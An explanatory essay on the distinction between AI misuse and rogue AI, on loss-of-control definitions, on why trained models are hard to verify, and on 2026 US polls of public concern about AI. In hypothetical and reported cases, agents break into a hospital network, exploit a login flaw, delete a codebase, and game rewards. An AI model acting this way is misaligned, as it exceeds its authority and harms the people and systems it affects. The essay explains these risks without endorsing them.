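# Public concern about AI misuse and rogue AI, and how much is known about preventing them

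## The two dangers, and why trained AI is hard to vouch for

Debate over the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often focuses on two dangers. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example in fraud, a cyberattack or weapons work. An AI system goes rogue when it takes harmful actions that neither its developer nor its user wanted or directed. Both dangers matter most for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and for agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Developers train these systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, which is a large part of why they struggle to promise that either danger is under control.

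*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power, so a model that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Unlike plain chatbots, agents can take actions such as creating files, operating websites or handing work to other agents, as Casper and Mindermann note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. Users can already give an agent control of a browser or a whole computer, often with access to their email and private files.

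### One hospital, three attacks

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records until the hospital pays a ransom, and the agent does it. This is misuse, because a person wanted the harm and used an AI system to cause it.

Now suppose a delivery company uses an agent to plan its routes. The calculations run slowly, so the agent breaks into the same hospital's network to use its computers, and the records system crashes. This agent has gone rogue, because nobody at the company or the AI developer told it to attack anything or would have approved of the attack.

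A careless instruction can lead to a case on the border between misuse and going rogue. Suppose a clinic manager needs a patient's old scans from the hospital and tells an agent to get them by tonight, whatever it takes. The hospital's system rejects the request, so the agent breaks in through a flaw in the login page. This is hardly misuse, because the manager did not intend a crime. It counts as going rogue, because the developer did not want a break-in either. But the manager's instruction did not rule one out, and a manager who suspected the agent might break in and didn't care would be close to misusing it.

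In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort such cases by which party, if any, is the adversary. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. (Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend.) They warn that real cases can mix the two, and they suggest combining the protections against each. This is sensible in the clinic example, because identity checks on customers might stop the criminal, but the manager would pass any check. Limits on which systems an agent can reach would help against both dangers.

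How much an AI does by itself doesn't determine which of the two dangers it poses. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Symantec had found an agent designed to run a full cyberattack without human intervention. Somebody built it for that purpose, so it is a case of misuse, like the criminal's attack.

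News coverage tends to blur this distinction. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) emphasizes the lack of supervision. Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, applies the word "rogue" to an agent that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during security testing by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system carried out the whole intrusion, but whether the agent went rogue depends on its instructions. If testers told it to attack a practice target, they ordered an attack, though not the one on Hugging Face, and the case would resemble the clinic's more than the delivery company's.

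### Errors, social effects and loss of control

Plenty of harm from AI involves neither misuse nor going rogue. A scheduling agent that misreads a date and cancels an operation, for example, has made an ordinary error. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line by overloading it because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They would class the harm as misalignment instead of a mistake if the system "knew" that the developer did not intend the result. They use "knew" very broadly, to cover a bias that training has instilled as well as anything like a plan.

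The line between an error and going rogue is hard to apply. In July 2025 an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, which Casper and Mindermann list among irreversible actions beyond what users had anticipated. If the agent's instructions gave it reason to think the deletion was forbidden, the case leans towards going rogue; if not, it was a serious error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, classes both unreliable output and loss of control as "malfunctions". We can therefore learn little from a count of AI malfunctions about how many systems went rogue.

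Social effects such as job loss also differ because the harm comes from many decisions added together. If hospitals replace their billing clerks with AI agents, the developer and the hospitals may all have done what they intended, and the software may have worked as designed. Bengio and colleagues class this harm as a systemic risk.

Loss of control is the severe end of going rogue, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Bengio and colleagues use the term in much the same way, for scenarios in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Others apply it to much less serious cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions and found no common one. It proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control, and strict loss of control, which is permanent and global. Deviation does not count as loss of control on that scale,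 though it may be an early warning.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) sets the bar much lower. Let $s_t$ be the state of the agent's surroundings at time $t$, $a_t$ the action it takes, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ the set of actions its operator has authorised. Loss of control occurs if, at any moment,

$$a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset,$$

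where $\Delta$ is the change that an outsider can observe, and no protection interrupts that change. So an unauthorised action with a real effect is enough. The attraction of this definition is that activity records can settle the matter without any guess about the agent's reasoning.

The definition gives odd results when applied to the hospital attacks, though. The delivery company's agent meets it, but the criminal's agent does not, because its operator authorised every step. The clinic's agent meets it only if "whatever it takes" stops short of authorising a break-in. In the severe sense, none of the three attacks is loss of control as long as somebody can still switch the agent off. A headline about "loss of control" could refer to any of these cases.

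### How developers make a frontier model

According to Bengio and colleagues, developers first collect a huge number of examples from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight.

The next stage is pre-training. For a language model, the training software feeds in a stretch of text, the network predicts the next word, and the software compares that prediction with the word that actually followed. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal about how computer networks fail. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.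 Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The result, a base model, continues text. It is not yet much of an assistant, and next-word prediction does not favour refusing over helping when the text is a request for help breaking into a hospital.

Post-training is meant to change that. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more common. Some scores are based on human preferences and others on automatic checks, such as whether code runs correctly or a sum is right. The scores only approximate what developers want, and a model can learn to get high scores in ways nobody intended, which is called reward gaming. In post-training, developers also train the model to refuse some requests, which is one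 of several safeguards against misuse.

Finally, developers build the model into a product. With a chat window and content filters, it becomes a chatbot. With software that gives it memory and lets it browse the web and run programs, it becomes an agent. Some developers keep the model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own machines and sell access. Others release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

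AI is now released on an enormous scale. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, estimated that almost a billion people used general-purpose AI. That number has since passed a billion, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a billion people each made one request a day, a fault that appeared once in ten million requests would appear a hundred times a day. These faults would also be correlated, because products in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, and a weakness in one model can show up in all of these products at once.

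### Why reading the code does not help

The hospital's login page is a written program. One of its instructions denies access after a wrong password, and an engineer can find that instruction, read it and correct it. Written programs have bugs too, and large ones surprise the people who wrote them, but an engineer can usually trace a fault to particular lines.

A frontier model also has code that people wrote. That code covers the training procedure and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output, and it could be identical for a model that breaks into hospital computer systems and a model that never does. The difference would lie in the weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers produced by training rather than chosen by a person. A developer can look at every weight, but no single one stands for "ask permission first", because the network spreads what it has learned across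 many units.

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Interpretability techniques try to explain the inner workings of models, but they rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. Developers also cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, so they discover some of them by running it.

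### Three gaps in understanding

Vouching for a model requires three abilities: saying exactly what behaviour people want, producing it reliably, and verifying that training has produced it. Casper and Mindermann organise their research agenda for building safe systems in the same order, using the engineering terms specification, implementation and verification. All three are incomplete today, and solving one would not solve the others.

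Rules that say exactly what people want from an AI are hard to write. "Never attack a computer system" would bar the security testers whom hospitals pay to attack their networks. "Never enter a system without its owner's permission" is better, but a criminal can claim to be the hospital's tester, and a chatbot may have no evidence except his word. He can also split the job into requests that an honest administrator would make, such as listing the software on a server, explaining a known flaw in it and writing a script to check for that flaw. Some developers now publish long documents, called specifications or constitutions, that try to draw these boundaries. Casper and Mindermann think disagreement between people about how AI should behave is fundamentally unsolvable, though voting and similar procedures can make a compromise acceptable.

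Even if the developer had a perfect rule, training works only through examples, and more than one habit can fit the same examples. Suppose the model learns to decline any request that mentions hacking. In training, that habit might match the rule every time. But it would not restrain the delivery company's agent, whose conversation was about vans and never mentioned hacking. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a lesson that fits its training data but is wrong elsewhere. They note a similar weakness in safeguards, some of which fail when a user writes in a language that is rare in the training data.

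Even if training also succeeds, and the model stays out of systems where it has no permission, the developer still cannot establish this. A model with the right rule and a model with the shallow habit would give the same answers in any test that mentions hacking, and inspecting the weights does not yet reliably tell them apart. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Without that assurance, a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to rest on weaker evidence.

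Verification alone would not be enough either. Even if a perfect checker could certify that a model follows its specification in every possible situation, the specification might allow attacks for anyone who claims to own the network. An attacker could then lie about owning the hospital's network, and the hospital would lose its records even though the certificate was accurate.

The word "alignment" refers to the intentions of both developers and users, which can conflict, as they do in the ransom attack. An agent that closely follows its user's wishes would have left the hospital alone while planning van routes, but it would also be very useful to the criminal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future AI agents with general intelligence pose catastrophic risks if misaligned, but that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk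 of catastrophic misuse. They think some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid making misuse easier. In the meantime, they favor robustness, control measures that do not depend on the model being aligned, and especially good governance.

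## What the public fears, and how polls measure it

Most Americans worry about AI harming people on its own, but when asked to choose, more pick misuse as the greater concern. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 52% were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

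In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This is compatible with the 33%, because people who feared both dangers still had to pick one in that question. Much of the apparent disagreement between AI polls comes from similar differences in the answers people could choose.

### The polls of autumn 2026

The 73% in Quinnipiac University's poll combines the 38% who were "very concerned" about human survival and the 35% who were "somewhat concerned". A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked about their day-to-day lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

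Support for rules was much more lopsided. 86% wanted to require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Quinnipiac also asked what US companies should do about the pace of development, giving four options. 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or none.

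A few days earlier, from 24 to 28 September, the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults. The Associated Press runs the centre with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (AP, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People could rate both goals as highly important, so the result doesn't show which they would choose if they had to give up one.

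Politico and CBS News both published polls in mid-September. Politico asked more than 2,000 adults how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*), and 22% saw a very small chance or none. Forty-eight percent wanted an outright pause in development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that the public would rather slow AI development than stop it.

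The polling company Ipsos then interviewed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, according to KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, as Guskin (2026), in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, reported. When the question was about themselves personally, people split 50% good to 49% bad. Ipsos also had people rate a series of possible dangers one at a time. The shares who saw a "high risk" were:

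- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the elimination of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- greater economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Members of both parties are concerned about AI, but Democrats more so than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans considered extinction a high risk. Politico found a smaller gap between 2024 voters, as 70% of Kamala Harris's and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of destruction. Young people are more negative about AI than their elders. Among adults under 30, 65% told Ipsos that AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

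### From a few thousand answers to a national percentage

A poll of 2,140 people can describe more than 200 million adults if the pollster picks them at random. For its panel, NORC draws random households from a list that covers about 97% of US households, then recruits them by mail, email, telephone and visits in person. Every household on the list has a known chance of selection. For each poll, NORC invites a random sample of the panel's members. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a July poll with 1,165 respondents, of whom 1,112 answered on the web and 53 by telephone. The staff removed 83 other interviews because the person had skipped at least half the questions, rushed, or given the same answer all the way down every grid.

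The people who answer never match the population exactly, so the pollster weights their answers. Suppose half of those who answer are graduates, but only 40% of all adults are. The pollster then counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.2. If 60% of graduates and 70% of non-graduates think AI is moving too fast, weighting raises the overall figure from 65% to 66%. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote at the same time.

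Weighting makes the sample more representative but usually less precise, because some people's answers count for more than others'. If $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

In the example with graduates, this comes to about 960, so the 1,000 weighted interviews are roughly as precise as 960 unweighted ones. The more the weights vary, the more precision is lost.

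This matters for the margin of error, the range around a result that allows for chance in who was sampled. At 95% confidence, and for a share $p$ of a simple random sample of $n$ people, it is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Pollsters normally quote it for $p = 0.5$, where it is largest. For the 2,140 people in AP-NORC's September poll the formula gives 2.1 percentage points, but the published margin is 2.9. Turning the formula round shows how many people a simple random sample would need for a margin of 2.9 points:

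$$n_{\text{eff}} = 0.25\left(\frac{1.96}{0.029}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}140.$$

So the poll has about the precision of a simple random sample a little over half its size. The ratio of the two sizes, about 1.9, is called the design effect, and this value is ordinary for a careful poll. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel survey of 1,330 adults, reports a design effect of 1.68. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.7 points, and multiplying this by the square root of 1.68 gives the 3.5 points that the centre published.

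Sampling error is too small to explain the main results. The gap between Quinnipiac's 52% and 33% is 19 points, and the margin of error on that gap would be about 8 points even if the effective sample were only 500 people. Margins are wider for subgroups. AP-NORC's margin in July was 3.7 points for the full sample but 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. Margins of that size could explain a 5-point difference between the parties, but not the 22-point difference on whether AI is moving too fast.

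A margin of error covers only random sampling error, though. In the July poll, about 25% of the households that NORC approached had joined the panel, and about 30% of the members it invited completed the survey, for an overall response rate of 7.4%. Weighting corrects for the missing people only to the extent that they resemble respondents of the same age, education and other weighted characteristics. If people who distrust technology also avoid online surveys, the poll would understate concern about AI, and weighting by age or education would not fully correct that. People with strong fears may also be more willing to answer, which would push the estimate of concern too high.

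### Why one fear can come out at 17% or 73%

Question wording affects poll results much more than sampling does. A good example is the question of whether AI might end humanity, which several pollsters asked in 2026. One of them, the online magazine The Argument, surveyed 3,008 voters in May and June.

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
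| Politico, September, as reported by Landymore | At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | about 67% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | "Very" concerned only | 38% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, as reported by Guskin | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September, as reported by Landymore | "Almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | 17% |

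Most of the drop from the top of the table to the bottom comes from differences in what counted as concern. Different dates and samples may explain some of it, but the two Politico figures come from the same people on the same days, as do the two Quinnipiac figures.

The answers also measure different things, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of human extinction could reasonably be very concerned about it, say it is unlikely, and be unsure whether 5% counts as a "moderate" chance or a "high risk". That person would fall in the first row of the table, perhaps in the next three, and in neither of the last two. Headlines saying that most Americans fear extinction and that most don't expect it can therefore both be accurate.

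None of these questions measures only the fear of rogue AI either, because misuse could also threaten human survival, for example if a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen. Of the polls in the table, only Quinnipiac's also separated misuse from rogue AI, in its question about humans and agents.

### Misuse, rogue AI and the order of people's worries

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about survival, and 33% of the whole sample were more concerned about autonomous agents than about human misuse. So at least 40% of the sample were concerned about survival but not more concerned about agents than about misuse. Some of them may think that a person with a powerful AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe, while others may fear rogue AI a great deal and misuse slightly more, and the poll question can't distinguish between these groups.

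In the Ipsos list, the item that the most people rated a high risk was "AI hacking secure computer systems". That would cover all three of the hospital attacks in the previous section, which include both misuse and rogue AI, so the result can't be counted as concern about one rather than the other. Extinction came last of the five items, but it is also far more extreme than the others. The list had no item for a rogue AI that does moderate damage, so we can't conclude that people rank rogue AI last.

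A danger can worry most people when a pollster asks about it by name and still rank low against other dangers. If everyone in a town rated their worry about AI fraud at 9 out of 10, job losses at 8 and rogue AI at 7, a poll that asked only about rogue AI would find the whole town worried. If the same people were asked for their single biggest worry, 0% would choose rogue AI, even though their opinions hadn't changed.

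The Argument found a similar gap among real voters, of whom 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but only 6% put AI among their top two political issues. This is odd if we take the 27% at face value, since few issues could matter more than likely extinction. Many of the 27% may hold the belief lightly. Others may see extinction as distant, or as something no politician will prevent, and vote on the cost of living because a vote might affect it. Both explanations are probably true of some people. Either way, the 27% figure is a poor guide to how many people would change their vote over AI.

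Unlike rankings, open questions let people answer in their own words, without a list from the pollster. The answers show what is already on people's minds but miss worries that people hold but didn't think of at that moment. AP's interviews with people across the country give some examples, though three people chosen by journalists can't represent the public. A truck driver in Minnesota said his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He also brought up the film *Terminator* and said he had no way of controlling where AI was going. A teacher talked about children and privacy, and a retirement-age woman in New Mexico talked about laziness and lost personal connections.

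The truck driver would probably have counted as "concerned" in a question about rogue AI but put job loss first in any ranking. That order makes sense, because he has a good idea of what losing his job to a machine would look like and knows rogue AI mostly from a film. Misuse is also easy to imagine, because people have dealt with online scams for years. This plausibly explains why misuse leads in Quinnipiac's forced-choice question, but the poll did not ask people for their reasons.

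People can also agree with an alarming statement about AI without opposing it. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), people rated statements about the use of AI in science and technology. 69.5% agreed at least somewhat that it would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. More people thought it would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%), even though 59.4% thought it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". A poll that asked only about harmful outcomes and boundaries would have made the public seem much more pessimistic.

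### Too fast, slower or stop

The share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast stays about the same when the answer options change. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that included "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. In that survey, 63% said "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% seven months later. But only 19% said the pace was about right, compared with AP-NORC's 27%, and 2% said "too slowly", compared with 8%. Some of the people who seem content with the pace may have no opinion about it. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist*, a somewhat higher share, 71%, said "too fast", according to TechRadar.

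A middle option has a larger effect on questions about harm and benefit. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and its published results mention no middle answer. Gallup (2026) asked about harm and good more generally and let people say that AI does equal amounts of each. 52% chose that answer and 39% said more harm, which leaves less than 10% for more good. The different wording makes the comparison inexact. But if the middle option explains most of the difference, most people who would otherwise have said "more good" chose the middle answer when it was available, while most of those who would have said "more harm" still did.

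Support for stopping AI development is the least stable of these results. It was 30% in Quinnipiac's poll, where people could choose slower development instead, and 48% in Politico's, where the alternative Landymore describes was to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits. Many people who want slower development would presumably accept a pause if the other choice were to continue as now.

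The arguments included in a poll's answer options matter too. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), so the mention of China did not persuade most voters to choose speed. But "careful" is an easy word to like, and the result doesn't show whether these voters wanted a six-month delay, a new regulator or just extra testing.

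### Do campaign groups get different answers?

Groups that campaign for AI regulation also commission polls, and they have an obvious interest in alarming results. They can choose favourable wording, put the frightening questions first, or publish only the results that help them. Fox News warns that wording and order can influence results, so independent polls can be skewed too, though independent pollsters don't have the same motive. A fair way to check for bias is to compare both kinds of poll on similar questions.

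The polls agree that voters support safety standards. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger oversight of AI, asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and having no regulation always lost. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent standards, which is arguably stronger evidence because the question mentioned slower development as a drawback. Fox News also found in May 2026 that voters ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

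Polling on human control gives a similar picture. Voters told the AI Policy Institute that developers should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control, and the result held across parties and age groups. The nearest independent figure is from AP-NORC, where eight in ten called human control a very important priority. That is a weaker commitment, because someone can call it a priority without agreeing to ban any system that lacks it.

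In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on the development of advanced AI until someone proves it safe. That is about twice the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll and well above Politico's 48%. Bias is one possible reason for the gap, but the question format could explain much of it. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents to the Institute's survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third supported both policies, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose. I would read the two-thirds figure as closer to the share of Americans who would accept a pause than the share who prefer one to every other policy.

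The samples also differ. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, whereas these campaign groups often use web panels that people typically join by signing up. A margin of error for such a panel depends on the assumption that weighting makes the sample behave like a random one. The published margins also imply quite small effective samples for two such polls, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) and Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). A third, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, shows how a published margin can overstate a poll's precision.

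| Poll | People | Simple margin | Published margin | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1,140 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 790 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 540 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 430 |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.19 | 2,000 |

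The margin in the last row is exactly what the formula gives for a simple random sample of 2,000, so it appears to make no allowance for weighting. The two polls above it have wider margins because they do. The smallest margin therefore comes from the least careful calculation and doesn't show that the poll is more precise. Allowing for weighting would not overturn a result as one-sided as the support for safety standards.

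Demand Progress also asked a question that mixes the two dangers. It asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, and gave as examples the development of weapons of mass destruction and "blackmailing users". Of those polled, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Building a weapon with AI is misuse, but blackmail could be the work of a criminal or of an AI system acting on its own, so a yes doesn't show whether a respondent feared misuse, rogue AI or both.

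The same poll asked whether companies should be "required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". This is close to the rule that many safety researchers would like, but the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. It also doesn't define proof, so a regulator couldn't use the answers to decide how much evidence to demand.

Such questions differ slightly in wording but describe very different policies. Quinnipiac's strictest option was to stop development until the safety of powerful systems "can be evaluated", a condition a developer might meet by running a good set of tests. The Future of Life Institute's question described a pause in development until safety is proven, which could last many years because no developer can yet prove it. Demand Progress's condition applies only to release, so a company could still build and test a dangerous system in private. Few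 respondents are likely to weigh these distinctions during a short online survey. The polls are good evidence that people want someone to check AI systems for safety and would accept slower progress in return, but they provide little evidence about which checks would be enough.

The Future of Life Institute found that adults' top choices to decide how very advanced AI is developed were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. The companies that develop AI came fourth. This fits with Quinnipiac's poll, in which 86% supported independent standards and trust in AI companies' leaders was low.

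### Outside the United States

All the results so far are for Americans, and there is no good reason to assume they hold elsewhere. International surveys exist, but comparing their results takes care. Ipsos (2026) surveyed roughly 21,000 adults online for Google between 22 September and 10 October 2025, in 21 countries including Germany, Poland, India, Japan and Brazil. With about 1,000 people in each country, the margin of error on a difference between two countries is at least 4 percentage points, before any allowance for weighting.

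Other problems could be larger. An online survey reaches nearly everyone in South Korea but misses much of India's population, and the Indians it misses are poorer and more rural. Translators may not find a word exactly as strong as "concerned", and people in some countries are more likely to pick the ends of a rating scale. Google also sells AI, so its choice of questions deserves the same scrutiny as a campaign group's. Pollsters would have to offer the same two-way choice in other countries to learn whether Quinnipiac's 52% to 33% split between misuse and autonomous agents is typical, rather than ask a general question about whether AI is exciting or worrying.

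## What makes public concern rise or fall

To measure whether concern about AI is growing, pollsters have to repeat the same question over several years. The statistics website Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare. In the few series that exist, concern mostly rose between 2021 and 2026, though in bursts, and it fell in one.

### The repeated measures

The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Nearly all of that rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share went from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is an obvious possible cause, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Since 2023 the overall share has stayed between 50%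 and 52%, but concern has moved in different directions among different age groups.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The country as a whole is about as concerned as it was three years ago.

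Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a series run with Bentley University, shows that the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The increase in the last year was largest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%.

Quinnipiac University found in April 2025 that 44% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026, it was 55%. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so many of the new pessimists may previously have been undecided.

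Anger has grown too. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults that ended on 1 August 2026, found that half were worried about AI and 30% were angry about it, up from 19% angry in late 2024. The respondents came from online panels, not a random sample, so part of the 11-point rise in anger could come from who signed up, but the rise is far too large to be chance alone.

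The share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried has dropped over three years to around four in ten, according to *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

### Why the series disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting year. In 2023, three years before the Foundation's article, the Pew and Gallup figures were already as high as they are now. Since 2023, those two series have been flat and the Foundation's has fallen, which is a much smaller conflict than one between "rising" and "falling". Gallup's series appears to rise sharply only if measured from 2025.

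The questions also measure different feelings. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so the share who are more concerned can rise without anyone becoming more worried. Someone who felt both equally in 2021 and has since become less excited about AI would now be "more concerned than excited", even if their answer to a question about worry alone stayed the same. This probably happened to some people, because the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

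Measured concern also depends on which word a survey uses. When YouGov (2026) let people tick every feeling that applied, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared", and either share could change without the other.

The Foundation's figure also covers only voters, while the other series cover all adults. Voters are older on average, and in Pew's data concern has fallen among people aged 50 to 64. That would lower concern in a series of voters relative to one of all adults, though I'd guess this matters less than the wording.

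### Did the rogue agents of summer 2026 change minds?

General measures of public concern don't support the idea that news of AI agents breaking into computer systems, which spread during the summer of 2026, caused the alarming polls that autumn. Quinnipiac University's "more harm than good" figure was 55% in March and 53% in September.

The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. The September poll had 1,202, as Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a Turkish news agency's report, notes. If weighting cost both polls about the same precision, September's margin was roughly 3.6 points, and the margin on the change between them is

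$$\sqrt{3.3^2 + 3.6^2} \approx 4.9.$$

The true change in general pessimism was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, which rules out a large rise but not a small one. This is also weak evidence about fear of rogue AI, because a person can be alarmed by an agent that attacks a company and still expect no change in their own daily life.

The rises in the other polls came too early for most of the summer's news to have caused them. Pew finished interviewing on 28 June, Semafor reported Gallup's results in late July, and Quinnipiac's jump had happened by March.

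A better test would ask the same question about human control or survival in spring and autumn. Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned about human survival can't be compared with an earlier figure, because its March release includes no question on survival or autonomous agents. YouGov's polls come closest to a before-and-after comparison. In March 2026, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI doing so.

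The September figures suggest that more people fear extinction from AI than from technology in general, even though AI is only one technology among many. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but naming AI could also bring to mind a specific danger that "a technology" doesn't.

An older poll, from late 2024, did name AI, and 36% of respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs' report *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Concern about extinction has therefore probably grown since then, but these figures don't link the growth to the summer.

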